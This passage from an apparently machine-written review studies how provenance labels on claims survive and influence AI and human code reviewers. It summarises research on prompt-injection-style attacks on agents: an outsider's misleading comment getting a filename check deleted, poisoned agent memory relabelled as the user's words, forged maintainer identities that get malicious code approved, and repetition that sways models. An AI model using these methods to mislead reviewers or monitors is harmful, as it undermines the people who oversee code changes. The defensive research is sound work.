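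There is little evidence on how much worse an AI reviewer does when the rationale is withheld. Thornton advises against stripping comments because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. Thornton argues that stripping removes helpful context, but these comments were written to mislead. The drop could also be chance, since the model scored the same 89% on uncommented code in the main test, where its four-point gain from false comments could have been chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 found more flaws after stripping, although the two sets of runs may have included different cases.

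Checking has limits of its own, because many reasons are not about code. The agent's pull request might contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the description | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The library already rejects unsafe names. | Giving the library unsafe names |
| Nothing else in the application relies on the check. | Searching and testing the application's code |
| The maintainer asked for simpler upload code. | Reading the issue |
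| Only staff can reach the upload page. | The server's settings, which may not be in the repository |
| We are replacing this page next month. | Asking someone who knows the plans |

Only the first two claims can be tested against code, and a test may be incomplete because a library that rejects one bad name may accept another. The third is about what someone asked for, so a link to the maintainer's post settles it. For the last two, a reviewer may have only the claim's source to judge by. Deleting the sentence removes the only reason offered for the change, while a label at least shows the reviewer whom to ask. A later section covers how much evidence human reviewers want for such claims.

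### Code first, rationale second

A project could get some of both benefits by reviewing each change twice. In the first pass, the reviewer sees only the code and writes down any concerns, such as "this removes a check on filenames". In the second, it reads the rationale with its provenance labels, and may drop a concern only if the code or a test supports doing so. The outsider's claim could not stop the reviewer from noticing the deletion, because the reviewer would have already written it down. The reviewer would also learn that the maintainer wanted simpler code and that the remark about redundancy came from someone else.

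Liu and Gao tested parts of this design in a "code first" presentation. deepseek-chat first gave a verdict without notes. It then received the notes, a warning that they came from a tool that is sometimes wrong, and an instruction to keep its verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave it a specific reason to change. This was the only presentation in which true notes measurably helped, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model received all the analyser's true notes. The gain against false assurances was also only 5 points, and adding separate checks did not combine the two benefits. They tried this version on one model while developing their methods and did not include it in the final test.

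Thornton ran each review twice, once with comments and once without, and counted a flaw as found if either run reported it. This detected 96.1% of flaws across four models, at twice the cost. Pooling two runs can only add findings, and Thornton did not measure false alarms, so the figure does not show whether the second run was worthwhile. The method also never uses the rationale to resolve a concern. If the run without comments flagged the deleted filename check, the flag would stay even if the documentation proved the check redundant.

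Neither study used real pull requests with reasons labelled by source, and apparently nobody else has either. A useful test would need to include legitimate changes as well as harmful ones, to measure false alarms. It would also need to run the second pass with and without the labels, since any benefit might come entirely from reading the code first.

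## Whether labels survive from one agent to the next

A reviewer can use a provenance label only if it arrives with the claim, and several agents may handle the claim. After one agent opens a pull request, a second may condense merged changes into release notes, a third may plan security work from those notes, and a memory store may keep a line about the project for later sessions. If the label is only a phrase in the text, any of them can drop it or replace the name of the outside account with "the team". An outsider can also write a false label.

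A claim's source can also be lost within a single agent, when the surrounding software condenses a long session into a summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and the software always inserted the summary as a user message. A stranger's claim in the summary therefore appears under the user's name. In one test, the user had stated which account to pay the rent to, and an attacker's notice gave another. A policy generator, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when it read the summary (59% for a second generator), and in none when it read the user's own words. The strongest summarising models usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted data, the category that includes the outsider's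 comment about the filename check.

Warnings also weaken as agents pass them on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) lists ways a restriction erodes between agents. For example, a summary turns an instruction to stop into a caveat, or repeated agreement absorbs a dissenting view. A label such as "Nobody has verified that claim" could easily weaken in the same ways. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces most of the loss in a chain of handovers to summaries of summaries, and reports that the loss disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record. The agents in that study passed on rules they had worked out for themselves, so this remedy may work less well for labels.

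### An unsupported claim and five agents

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether attaching a record to a claim protects it. They took claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the available Wikipedia evidence could neither confirm nor refute. Five agents handled each claim in sequence. Each agent was a fresh call to a small open model of 4 to 8 billion parameters and was asked to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although it had no new evidence to check the claim against.

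In one arrangement, Cao and Dou used the same model for all five stages, testing Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B in turn. In the other, the claim went from Qwen to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, always in that order. The baseline agents passed on plain text, while the others received and returned a structured record containing the claim, its support status, source, evidence and transmission history.

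A classifier then compared each output with the original claim. An output counted as equivalent if each text implied the other, and as expanded if it kept the original claim but added to it. Cao and Dou also measured the share of each output that neither the claim nor the evidence supported. The table gives the results after the fifth agent.

| Result at stage five | One model, plain text | One model, record | Mixed models, plain text | Mixed models, record |
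|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Unsupported share of the output | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |
| Record kept at this stage | – | 91.45% | – | 99.93% |

Cao and Dou do not give the number of claims, but the mixed-chain percentages fit 500 claims run three times each. At that size, chance cannot explain these differences.

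It is less clear that provenance explains these results, because the record changed the format of the task as well as its content. In the first three stages of the mixed chain, every output with a record was equivalent to the original, with a distance in meaning of 0.000, apparently because the models copied the sentence into the claim field. A baseline agent had to write a "verified" summary of a single sentence, which invites additions and corrections. Some of its contradictions may have been improvements, since Cao and Dou point out that an output that contradicts an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

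Cao and Dou did not test a record with only a claim field, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the format alone. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), which examines how agents hand over requirements, includes a similar control, comparing free text with structured text without adding checks to either. Cao and Dou also did not remove fields one at a time, so the benefit could have come from the source, the history or just the word "unsupported". Copying is rarely an option in real work, where an agent has to condense, say, forty comments into a paragraph.

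The figures for keeping the record need more care because each output was checked against the record supplied at that stage, not the one at the start of the chain. An output passed if it was valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), contained a claim, and gave the support status, source, evidence and history that the agent should have returned. In the mixed chain, the pass rates for the five stages were 100%, 100%, 99.67%, 64.60% and 99.93%. Mistral failed on more than a third of the records at stage four, just before Granite passed 99.93% at stage five. Cao and Dou acknowledge that a high rate at stage five does not mean the record survived the earlier stages.

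Their figures do allow an estimate of how many records passed at every stage. The share cannot exceed the lowest single rate, and it is smallest if no two failures fell on the same record:

> at most: 64.60%
>
> at least: 100% − (0.33% + 35.40% + 0.07%) = 64.20%

So about 64% of records passed through the mixed chain without a failure. For the single-model chains, the same calculation gives a range of 52% to 84%. The published rates combine all the checks, so some failures may have been malformed JSON with the source intact. Software could also repair most of the failures by reattaching the record it gave the agent to the output, instead of relying on the model to copy it.

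Every record in this experiment was correct at the start, and nobody tried to forge one. Cao and Dou also did not test whether the records led to better decisions. *LDP* (2026), which describes a protocol for communication between agents, gives some reason to doubt that they would. In its test, a model that combined other agents' answers scored 7.65 for decision quality with accurate provenance and 7.85 with none, though the difference could be due to chance.

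### A record for the filename check

Cao and Dou's five fields are a reasonable start, but a maintainer would also want the commenter's exact words and standing in the project. The table shows a possible record for the filename check and which part of the system should supply each entry.

| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The filename check is redundant. | Model |
| Original words | "The library already rejects those names, so this check is redundant." | Software, from the comment |
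| Source | Comment 17 on the issue, from an outside account | Software, once the model has picked the comment |
| Standing | No rights over this code | Software, from the project's settings |
| Time | When the account posted the comment | Software |
| Support status | Unchecked | Software, until a test result arrives |
| Evidence | None | Software, from test logs |
| History | The issue tool fetched the comment; the coding agent repeated its claim in the pull request | Software |

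Software should fill in as much of the label as possible, for the same reason that integrity labels belong outside the model. The weak point is the choice of comment 17, because software can confirm that the comment exists and contains the quoted words, but not that the model relied on it. If the commenter had written "probably", the quotation would also let a reader three agents later see it.

When the release-note agent rewrites the claim, it should create a new record that points to this one and leave the old record unchanged. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) uses this kind of format. Each item has an origin type, a creation time that nobody can change, and a pointer back to the original material, through intermediate summaries if necessary. One of the five origin types is for the model's own inferences, so a reader can tell a guess from a document. The release note needs to include only the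 record's identifier, which is easier to preserve than eight fields.

### A proposed common format

Agents from different companies would need to agree on a label format. Morrison (2026) proposes one in *Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output*, an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Morrison submitted the draft as an individual in August 2026. It is not a standard, and it will expire in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

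The draft attaches a label to a single assertion. The label names the kind of source that corroborated the assertion, with an optional identifier and time. In Morrison's example, the assertion is that a changelog has an entry for a particular date. Its label shows that the system read the file, and gives the identifier and time of that reading.

The kind of source must come from a fixed list of eight identifiers, including file searches, the project's commit log and queries to outside services. The list is closed so that a system cannot invent a new category that makes a claim look better supported. The identifier "unverified-inference" means that nothing on the list corroborated the claim, and a reader must treat any unknown label the same way. The reader may require several kinds of source before acting. Morrison suggests two if the action affects only the reader's own system and three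 if it has effects elsewhere. When three are required, the reader must also repeat each observation independently.

An honest agent would label "the check is redundant" as "unverified-inference", which is better than the original description. But the list has no label for the outside account. If the agent fetched the thread through an outside service, it could arguably use the label for such services, since the comment contains the claim. Once the agent repeats the claim in its commit message, the commit log contains it too. A later agent could then count two kinds of source and reach the lower threshold, although both come from one stranger's comment.

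The draft also does not require a system's labels to be true. It specifies how readers should interpret labels but provides no cryptographic link between a label and what the system observed. Morrison states that readers must not take a label as evidence of corroboration, because it is only the system's declaration about its own behaviour.

### Forged labels and signed ones

Anyone who can write text can imitate a label made of text. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well a reader can defend itself if it has nothing but the text:

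> P(accepts a genuine record) − P(accepts a forged record) ≤ d

Here d measures how far genuine and forged records differ as text. It is 1 if they never look alike and 0 if the forger matches the genuine ones perfectly. When d is 0, a reader that accepts 90% of genuine records will also accept 90% of forged ones, and a better model or prompt won't change that. The outsider who signs a comment "the library's maintainers" exploits this limit.

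A digital signature gives the reader something besides the text. The issuer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, and signs it with a secret key. Anybody with the matching public key can then confirm who issued the record and that it is unchanged. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply this to the prompts that agents derive from one another:

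> signature = Sign(hash(text, identifier, parent, policy, metadata), agent's key)

The parent field identifies the prompt that the new one came from, so a reader can check the whole line of descent. A separate chain of hashes covers the agent's working state. Each hash includes the previous one, so inserting or deleting a step makes the later hashes wrong.

Suppose GitHub signed a record of the outsider's comment. The signature would show that this account posted these words, but the library might still accept unsafe names. The coding agent's signature on its description would show that the agent issued that text and named the comment as its parent, but not that the description follows from the comment. The signature would be valid even if the agent had dropped a "probably" or credited the wrong comment. Rajagopalan and Rao, who build on a platform developed by Rajagopalan's company, concede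 a similar point about their own system. It enforces policies without verifying intent, and it cannot make a bad policy correct.

Signing each record separately also doesn't reveal when one is missing. If a maintainer later replied that the library accepts some unsafe names, an agent could pass on the signed comment and omit the signed reply. Fei and colleagues address this problem for user messages. Their software authenticates each message on arrival and carries it forward word for word, along with a commitment to the complete, ordered list. If a message is forged, out of order or missing, the agent gets no permissions for that turn. In 40 attacked test runs with this safeguard, no attacker's action succeeded, although the agent itself still read the summary.

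Authenticating the user's words protects what the user said. Fei and colleagues show that it does not help when the user leaves a value to be read from a document, and that the software would then have to authenticate the document's source. Even with that check, the filename comment would be an authentic statement by an outsider.

### Labels in agent memory

A session may read text from an agent's long-term memory weeks after it was stored, when the original thread is no longer in the prompt. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow. The model that writes the memory stores this as "user workflow memory", and a later session treats the web page's suggestion as the user's habit. With one small model, 99% of stored notes recast outside text in this way, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to a harmful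 action, so counting only successful attacks would have missed most of the lost labels.

Asking the model to include readable source cues in its notes did not help. In a set of 30 attacks, the attack success rate rose from 86.7% to 96.7% with one model and stayed at 100% with another. Keeping the source in fields that only the platform can write, and checking those fields before the agent acts, did work. Under this rule, a claim has no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. No unauthorised high-risk action got through, but this was nearly guaranteed because a rule requires the user's recorded confirmation for such actions.

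The tests with damaged fields are more informative. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance data, still no attack succeeded, but the system became less convenient to use because the share of legitimate actions that went through dropped to 81.4%. Forging 10% of the confirmations weakened security, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) identifies three ways an attacker can hide where a memory came from. The agent can paraphrase outside text into its own note, a trusted tool can return the text as its output, or several planted notes can agree with each other. Louck's system permanently records each item's origin when the agent writes it, and anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted. Across eight models, these attacks succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended agent and never against this system.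 The system still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had corroborated.

The labels also survived in Mem0, a commercial memory framework that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without the defence and in none of the 96 runs with it, because the labels were kept in a separate log that Mem0 could not edit. The defence still depends on the first label being correct. Louck's comparison with older defences is also weaker than it looks. *PerMIT* (2026), which describes another memory system, points out that one baseline, meant to represent CaMeL and FIDES, treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted. That baseline's failures do not show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail.

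An agent can keep track of sources without making its memory less useful. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that requires every stored claim to point to at least one verbatim passage, in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. The system scored 48.3 on a test of 400 questions about long dialogues, and the next-best system scored 40.7. It also searches memory differently from the other systems, so the pointers may account for only part of the difference.

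A memory system can also use labels to decide which notes the model sees. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on a system whose labels describe the channel a note came through, not whether it is true. Whoever writes a note can lower its trust level but cannot raise it above their own. Plain false statements that made up 1.2% of the memory cut accuracy on a standard test from 85% to 30%, and a filter that inspected content refused none of 360 false statements. The labels were intact but made no measurable difference. The system ranked notes by adding a trust score to a measure of how closely each note matched the question. At the default setting, trust could outweigh a similarity difference of at most 0.175, but the false notes gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the question's wording.

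Giving trust more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most untrusted notes were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted channels, the system retrieved no note containing the answer for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. The memory of an agent that maintains an open-source project could look much like this second case, since strangers report many of the bugs. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted notes in the results instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system.

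## Whether AI readers weigh a claim by its labelled source

Even if the filename claim still has its original label when it reaches an AI reviewer, the label helps only if the reviewer's judgement depends on it. The obvious test is to change only the named source and see whether the verdict changes.

How the reviewer's response changes with the source also matters. It would be useful if the reviewer tested the library when the claim came from an outside account, and accepted the claim more quickly when it came from the library's own documentation. A verdict that depended on something mostly unrelated to the claim's truth, such as the account's follower count, would be harmful.

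### Two sources that disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran this test with facts that no model could have learned in training. They took 373 invented people, buildings, companies and other things, and made pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. Each of 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, read both tables and answered a multiple-choice question about the detail. The researchers asked once without sources and once with an invented source for each table (a government agency, newspaper, social media user or named person). They showed all 7,440 pairs in both orders, because an option's position often affects which one a model picks.

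They measured the effect of the sources as a change in probability:

> source preference = P(answer A | both sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

In an invented example, two texts disagree about whether a library rejects unsafe names. Without sources, a model gives "it does" a probability of 50%. When the software credits "it does" to an outside account and "it doesn't" to the documentation, the probability falls to 38%. The source preference is −12 points, in favour of the documentation.

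The models favoured governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The preferences can be small even when the ranking is consistent. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, preferred a government agency to a social media user by only 3.4 points on average, but it preferred a government agency to a table marked "No source available" by 29.6 points.

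All 13 models also favoured a table with any named source, even an invented username, over one marked "No source available". A provenance label that names an outside account is meant to make readers cautious, but it could make the claim more persuasive than a label saying its source is unknown.

Schuster and colleagues made both versions of each fact equally plausible, so their experiment cannot show whether following the ranking makes a model more accurate. Preferring official sources is a sensible default for dates of birth. The filename check depends on how models rank a maintainer, the documentation and a stranger, which the experiment did not test. The researchers also had the models choose an answer without reasoning first, and a coding agent that reasons at length might behave differently.

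A careful reader with two conflicting tables and no other evidence would often decline to answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, with or without named sources. Naming the sources raised that probability from 46% to 56% for one Qwen model and lowered it from 59% to 46% for another. Labels did not reliably make the models more likely to leave a question open, as an AI reviewer should with an untested claim about a library.

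### Popularity and repetition

Every model tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Circulation and follower counts are weak evidence that a particular fact is right. Demographic cues had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, older people, people with academic titles, and newspapers from the same place as the subject. The preference for local newspapers may be reasonable, since they often have more direct access to the facts.

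Developers cannot rely on asking the model to learn these preferences. Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer significantly contradicted the preference the model had shown when choosing between facts.

Repetition had a much larger effect than any of these cues. The researchers set a government agency's version against one from social media users, which they presented in three ways.

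| Presentation of the social media version | Average shift towards it, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to the social media version, but in the third they kept favouring the government's. The second case is the most worrying because both copies carried the same username, so the models had no new source to consider.

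By the time a reviewer reads the filename claim, it may appear in the outsider's comment, the agent's notes, the pull request description and a commit message. Correct labels on all four copies would show that they come from one account, but these results suggest that a model might still be swayed by the number of copies. Software could reduce this risk by showing the claim once, with a list of the places where it appears. But models might then give too little weight to real agreement, since two users who shared a single table barely influenced them.

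### Who wrote the code

Shahriar and colleagues tested labels in a setting closer to the filename check. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. In one experiment, they told the models in the prompt that the code was written by either a newly hired junior developer or a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities. In another, they told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable or as safe.

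The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model flagged the code when it had the alarming label than when it had the reassuring one. A negative number means the model flagged the code more often when it had the reassuring label.

| Model | Junior developer vs security engineer: vulnerable code | Same labels: harmless code | Marked "vulnerable" vs "safe": vulnerable code | Same labels: harmless code |
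|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 18 | 41 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 23 | 28 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 25 | −9 | −14 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | −6 | −9 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −2 | 28 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In every row, correct and false flags rise or fall by similar amounts. Across all the cues in the study, the regression slope between the two was 0.994. Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 whatever the label, which is barely better than chance because half of the functions were vulnerable.

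This pattern alone does not prove that the models used the labels badly. A careful reviewer who could not tell whether a function was safe might also consider the author's record, and would then flag more of a novice's code, whether or not it was vulnerable. Shahriar and colleagues attached every label to the same code, so the labels carried no information that could have improved accuracy. Considering the author's experience might improve accuracy slightly in a project where new developers do write more vulnerable code.

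Other results make this charitable reading less convincing. In a second version of the author test, the labels described either a long-time contributor known for making code faster or a first-time contributor whose earlier work had been rejected as inefficient. Speed has little to do with security, but the average gap in the five open models rose from 18 points to 24.

The models' reasons were often wrong as well. GPT 5.2 passed nine vulnerable functions both without a label and with the junior developer's name, but flagged them when the prompt credited the security engineer. It identified the real flaw in only two of the nine and was partly right about two more. In one of the rest, it reported a memory error that did not exist.

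The author's name barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts, but the model flagged vulnerable code 28 points more often after a "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that the name still had an effect, because 12 verdicts on vulnerable functions changed in the expected direction and 15 in the opposite one. Ordinary variation between runs could explain so few changes among 435 functions. There is stronger evidence that resistance to one kind of label does not protect a model from another. For this model, a false entry in the "support status" field of a provenance record might do more damage than a false name in the source field.

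The gap between the author labels averaged 17 points for flaws that require following a program's state, such as the use of memory after the program has released it, and 9 points for flaws with an obvious pattern. The filename claim depends on how a separate library behaves, so it probably belongs with the first, harder group, where a label has more influence.

### Opinions and the author's nationality

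Some labels change a model's judgement for reasons unrelated to reliability. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others credited the same text to a person, sometimes of a stated nationality, or to a language model.

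*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, preprint) reports average agreement above 90% when statements had no author. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2% overall and 24.4% on politics and international relations. On those topics, agreement dropped by 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for o3-mini. Mistral's 4.5% drop could be due to chance.

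One statement argued that Taiwan is a sovereign country. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model used the label to predict what the author should think, then lowered its agreement because the statement didn't match. On the war in Gaza, by contrast, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements credited to Chinese people.

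These were mostly matters of opinion, so lower agreement does not necessarily mean less accurate answers. But agreement was lower even though the arguments were the same, so a label that names an author's country could also affect how a model reads a technical claim. Many accounts show a location, but a provenance record does not need to include it.

Labels that name an AI as the source can also affect a model's judgement. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of the published study, reports that most of the models agreed slightly less with a text when told that another AI had written it. It recommends asking each question twice, with and without the source. If the two verdicts on the pull request differed, the maintainer would know that the label had mattered and could then test the library.

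### Why a useful label is worth forging

A model that ignores labels gains nothing from an accurate one. A model that responds to labels can discount a stranger's claim, but an outsider can exploit the same response by using someone else's name. If the reader sees only text, and the forgery looks exactly like a genuine label, then:

> forger's gain = P(accepts the claim | "maintainer") − P(accepts the claim | "outside account")

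Suppose an AI reviewer accepts the redundancy claim 80% of the time from a maintainer and 30% of the time from an outside account. Honestly labelling an outside account's claim protects the project by lowering acceptance by 50 points, but forging a maintainer label raises it by the same amount. Training the reviewer to give labels more weight would increase both effects.

Forging an author's name on a code change takes little skill, because Git, the program most projects use to record changes, lets anyone enter any name and email address. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* describes a 2026 demonstration by Manifold Security, a security company, in which a reviewer based on Claude approved malicious code under a trusted developer's forged name. The workflow was set to approve code from "recognized industry legends".

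A workflow with that rule would be unsafe with almost any model. Shahriar and colleagues simulated a review tool without such a rule. Their attacker used the email address of a well-known Linux maintainer, invented a list of passed security checks, and added a remark about the cost of false alarms. Attacks of this kind suppressed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities a model had previously detected. Because the attack combined these tactics, the result does not show how much the maintainer's address contributed.

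A digital signature would expose a forged name, but Shahriar and colleagues cite research in which 95.4% of users did not sign their commits. A label that software fills in from a site's login records is harder to forge, but the reader can still give it too much weight.

### Telling a model what to distrust

Developers can also mark outside text in the prompt and tell the model not to trust it. This warning might stop the model from obeying instructions in the text, and it might make the model less likely to believe the text's claims, but it could do one without the other. Only the second effect would help with the filename check, since the outsider's comment contains no instruction.

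The tables in *Whose Facts Win?* contained facts and no instructions, so changes in the models' answers reflect which claim they accepted. Schuster and colleagues tried adding an instruction to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, ending with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The models then followed their original source preferences more closely, but in most cases repeated claims still disrupted the ranking of sources. The instruction was general and did not mark any one table as untrusted, so a more specific warning might work better.

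Training had a larger effect. The researchers made a copy of Gemma-3-4B and trained it to answer as the original would have answered if nothing had been repeated:

> loss = 0.2 × D(original, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, copy with repetition)

D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those the original gives without repetition. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary answers close to the original's, and the second penalises the copy for being swayed by a repeated table. Training used only newspapers and named people as sources, while the tests used government agencies and social media users, so the model could not rely on memorising which kind of source to favour.

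When a government agency and a social media user disagreed, the effect of repetition on the answer fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 after training and with an instruction to consider credibility. The preference for the government's version rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. On these averages, the government's version would stay just ahead even if the social media user's version were repeated.

This shows that training can make a model less likely to accept a repeated claim, at least in one small model choosing between two answers. The training does not teach the model which sources are reliable, because the target was the original model's own ranking. A model that ranked accounts with many followers highly would be trained to keep doing so. To make an AI reviewer give a maintainer's tested result more weight than a popular stranger's guess, a developer would need training examples in which that choice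 led to the right answer.

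## How human reviewers weigh a rationale by its source

No published experiment seems to have shown human reviewers the same code change with the same stated reason and varied only the source of that reason. Most experiments vary who wrote the code. For the filename check, that would mean telling some reviewers that an agent deleted the check and others that a person did. A test of provenance labels would have to measure whether reviewers treat "the check is redundant" differently when they know that an outsider wrote it in a comment.

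*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares its own survey with eight related studies, none of which varies the source of a rationale. Another experiment, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), varies whether programmers see an explanation at all. In it, 173 programmers attempted a short JavaScript problem and then received an AI's solution with or without AI-written comments. The comments affected how closely final answers resembled the AI's, regardless of the programmers' expertise. Explanatory text can therefore change what people do with code, but because the AI wrote every comment, the result doesn't show whose explanation a programmer would believe.

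### What reviewers report

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about pull requests written by human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten of the AI-generated ones. Asked about their initial trust in the code, 64.9% said they trusted AI-generated pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-generated ones more.

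The table shows the evidence respondents most often accept as enough to approve a change, and what they typically do about a part that is probably fine but that they can't verify in time.

| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough evidence: I can reason through the critical cases myself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough evidence: the explanation from the author (or from the person who prompted the AI) | 15.9% | 8.8% |
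| Remaining doubt: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Remaining doubt: approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Remaining doubt: ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Remaining doubt: refuse to approve until it is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The differences in the rows on explanations and on asking another reviewer could be due to chance. The others are too large for that.

Respondents also reported relying less on what they are told about an AI-authored change. The share who ask for clarification when checking complicated logic fell from 70.9% to 50.0%. When they ranked eight review activities by time spent, reading the description to understand the intent dropped from an average rank of 2.98 to 4.01, and running the code rose from 5.98 to 4.91. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." A reviewer who works this way would test the library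 whether or not a label named the outsider, so the label would mainly save time by showing which claim to test.

Other answers suggest how the missing source could mislead. For AI-authored changes, 57.5% of respondents consider the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and 32.3% consider the reputation of the AI tool. In the filename example, that person is the maintainer, who knows the project well and asked only for simpler code. A reviewer who relied on the maintainer's expertise would trust a stranger's claim about the library as if it were the maintainer's. Asking the maintainer for clarification might not help, because the maintainer may never have noticed the comment.

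All these figures are self-reported. Rahman and colleagues did not observe anyone reviewing code, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Each question about human authors also appeared just above its AI counterpart, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of changes for human and AI authors. Of the 158 who found AI-authored pull requests harder to approve, 26.6% mentioned their size or volume, so some of the extra caution may be about large changes, whoever wrote them.

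*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, describes a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, apparently the same one. Respondents did not treat AI authorship in itself as a reason for rejection. Their willingness to review depended on things like a limited scope, a responsive contributor and a rationale grounded in the project. "The check is redundant" would be a poorly grounded rationale. A grounded version would name the library's version and point to the line where the application passes the filename to the library.

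### Experiments that change only the author

The largest relevant experiment is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. Some saw simple code and others complex code, and a label attributed the revision to either a human or an AI. Singh and colleagues controlled for whether the revision was correct, so they could count accepted wrong revisions separately from rejected correct ones.

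The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions. If about half the participants saw each label, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but it would probably have detected an effect as large as the shifts in the survey. Participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, but the experiment did not show that the label mattered more for complex code. That is discouraging for claims like the one about the filename check, since a reviewer might hope that a label would help most when a claim is hard to verify.

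*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that people fixed more bugs when they were told that an AI had written the code. The researchers gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot, and told only half of them where the code came from. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 did not realise that it was AI-generated. The informed group fixed an average of 57.7% of the bugs and the other group 44.6%, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042).

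The informed group seems to have checked the code more closely. They used the editor's tools for tracing code 4.6 times per task, compared with 2.8 in the other group, and reported more effort. But the difference in tracing was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.078), nor were several other differences, and Tang and colleagues compared many measures in a small sample. Because every routine the participants had to check contained a bug, the study can't show whether the label would have led people to waste effort on sound code.

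In an earlier experiment, from 2020, Huang and colleagues had 37 students review pull requests attributed to a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded their eye movements and brain activity. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the students accepted the machine-labelled changes slightly less often. The "machine" was an automated repair tool, since coding agents did not yet exist. Tang and colleagues cite another study from that year in which repair tools produced every patch but some patches carried a human label. The label changed where reviewers looked, which suggests that it can affect how people read code, whatever they decide about it.

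### Why the results may differ

Tang and colleagues counted fixed bugs and recorded how people searched, whereas Singh and colleagues recorded decisions to accept or reject. A label could make reviewers read more carefully without changing most of their verdicts, especially if the extra reading doesn't reveal the flaw.

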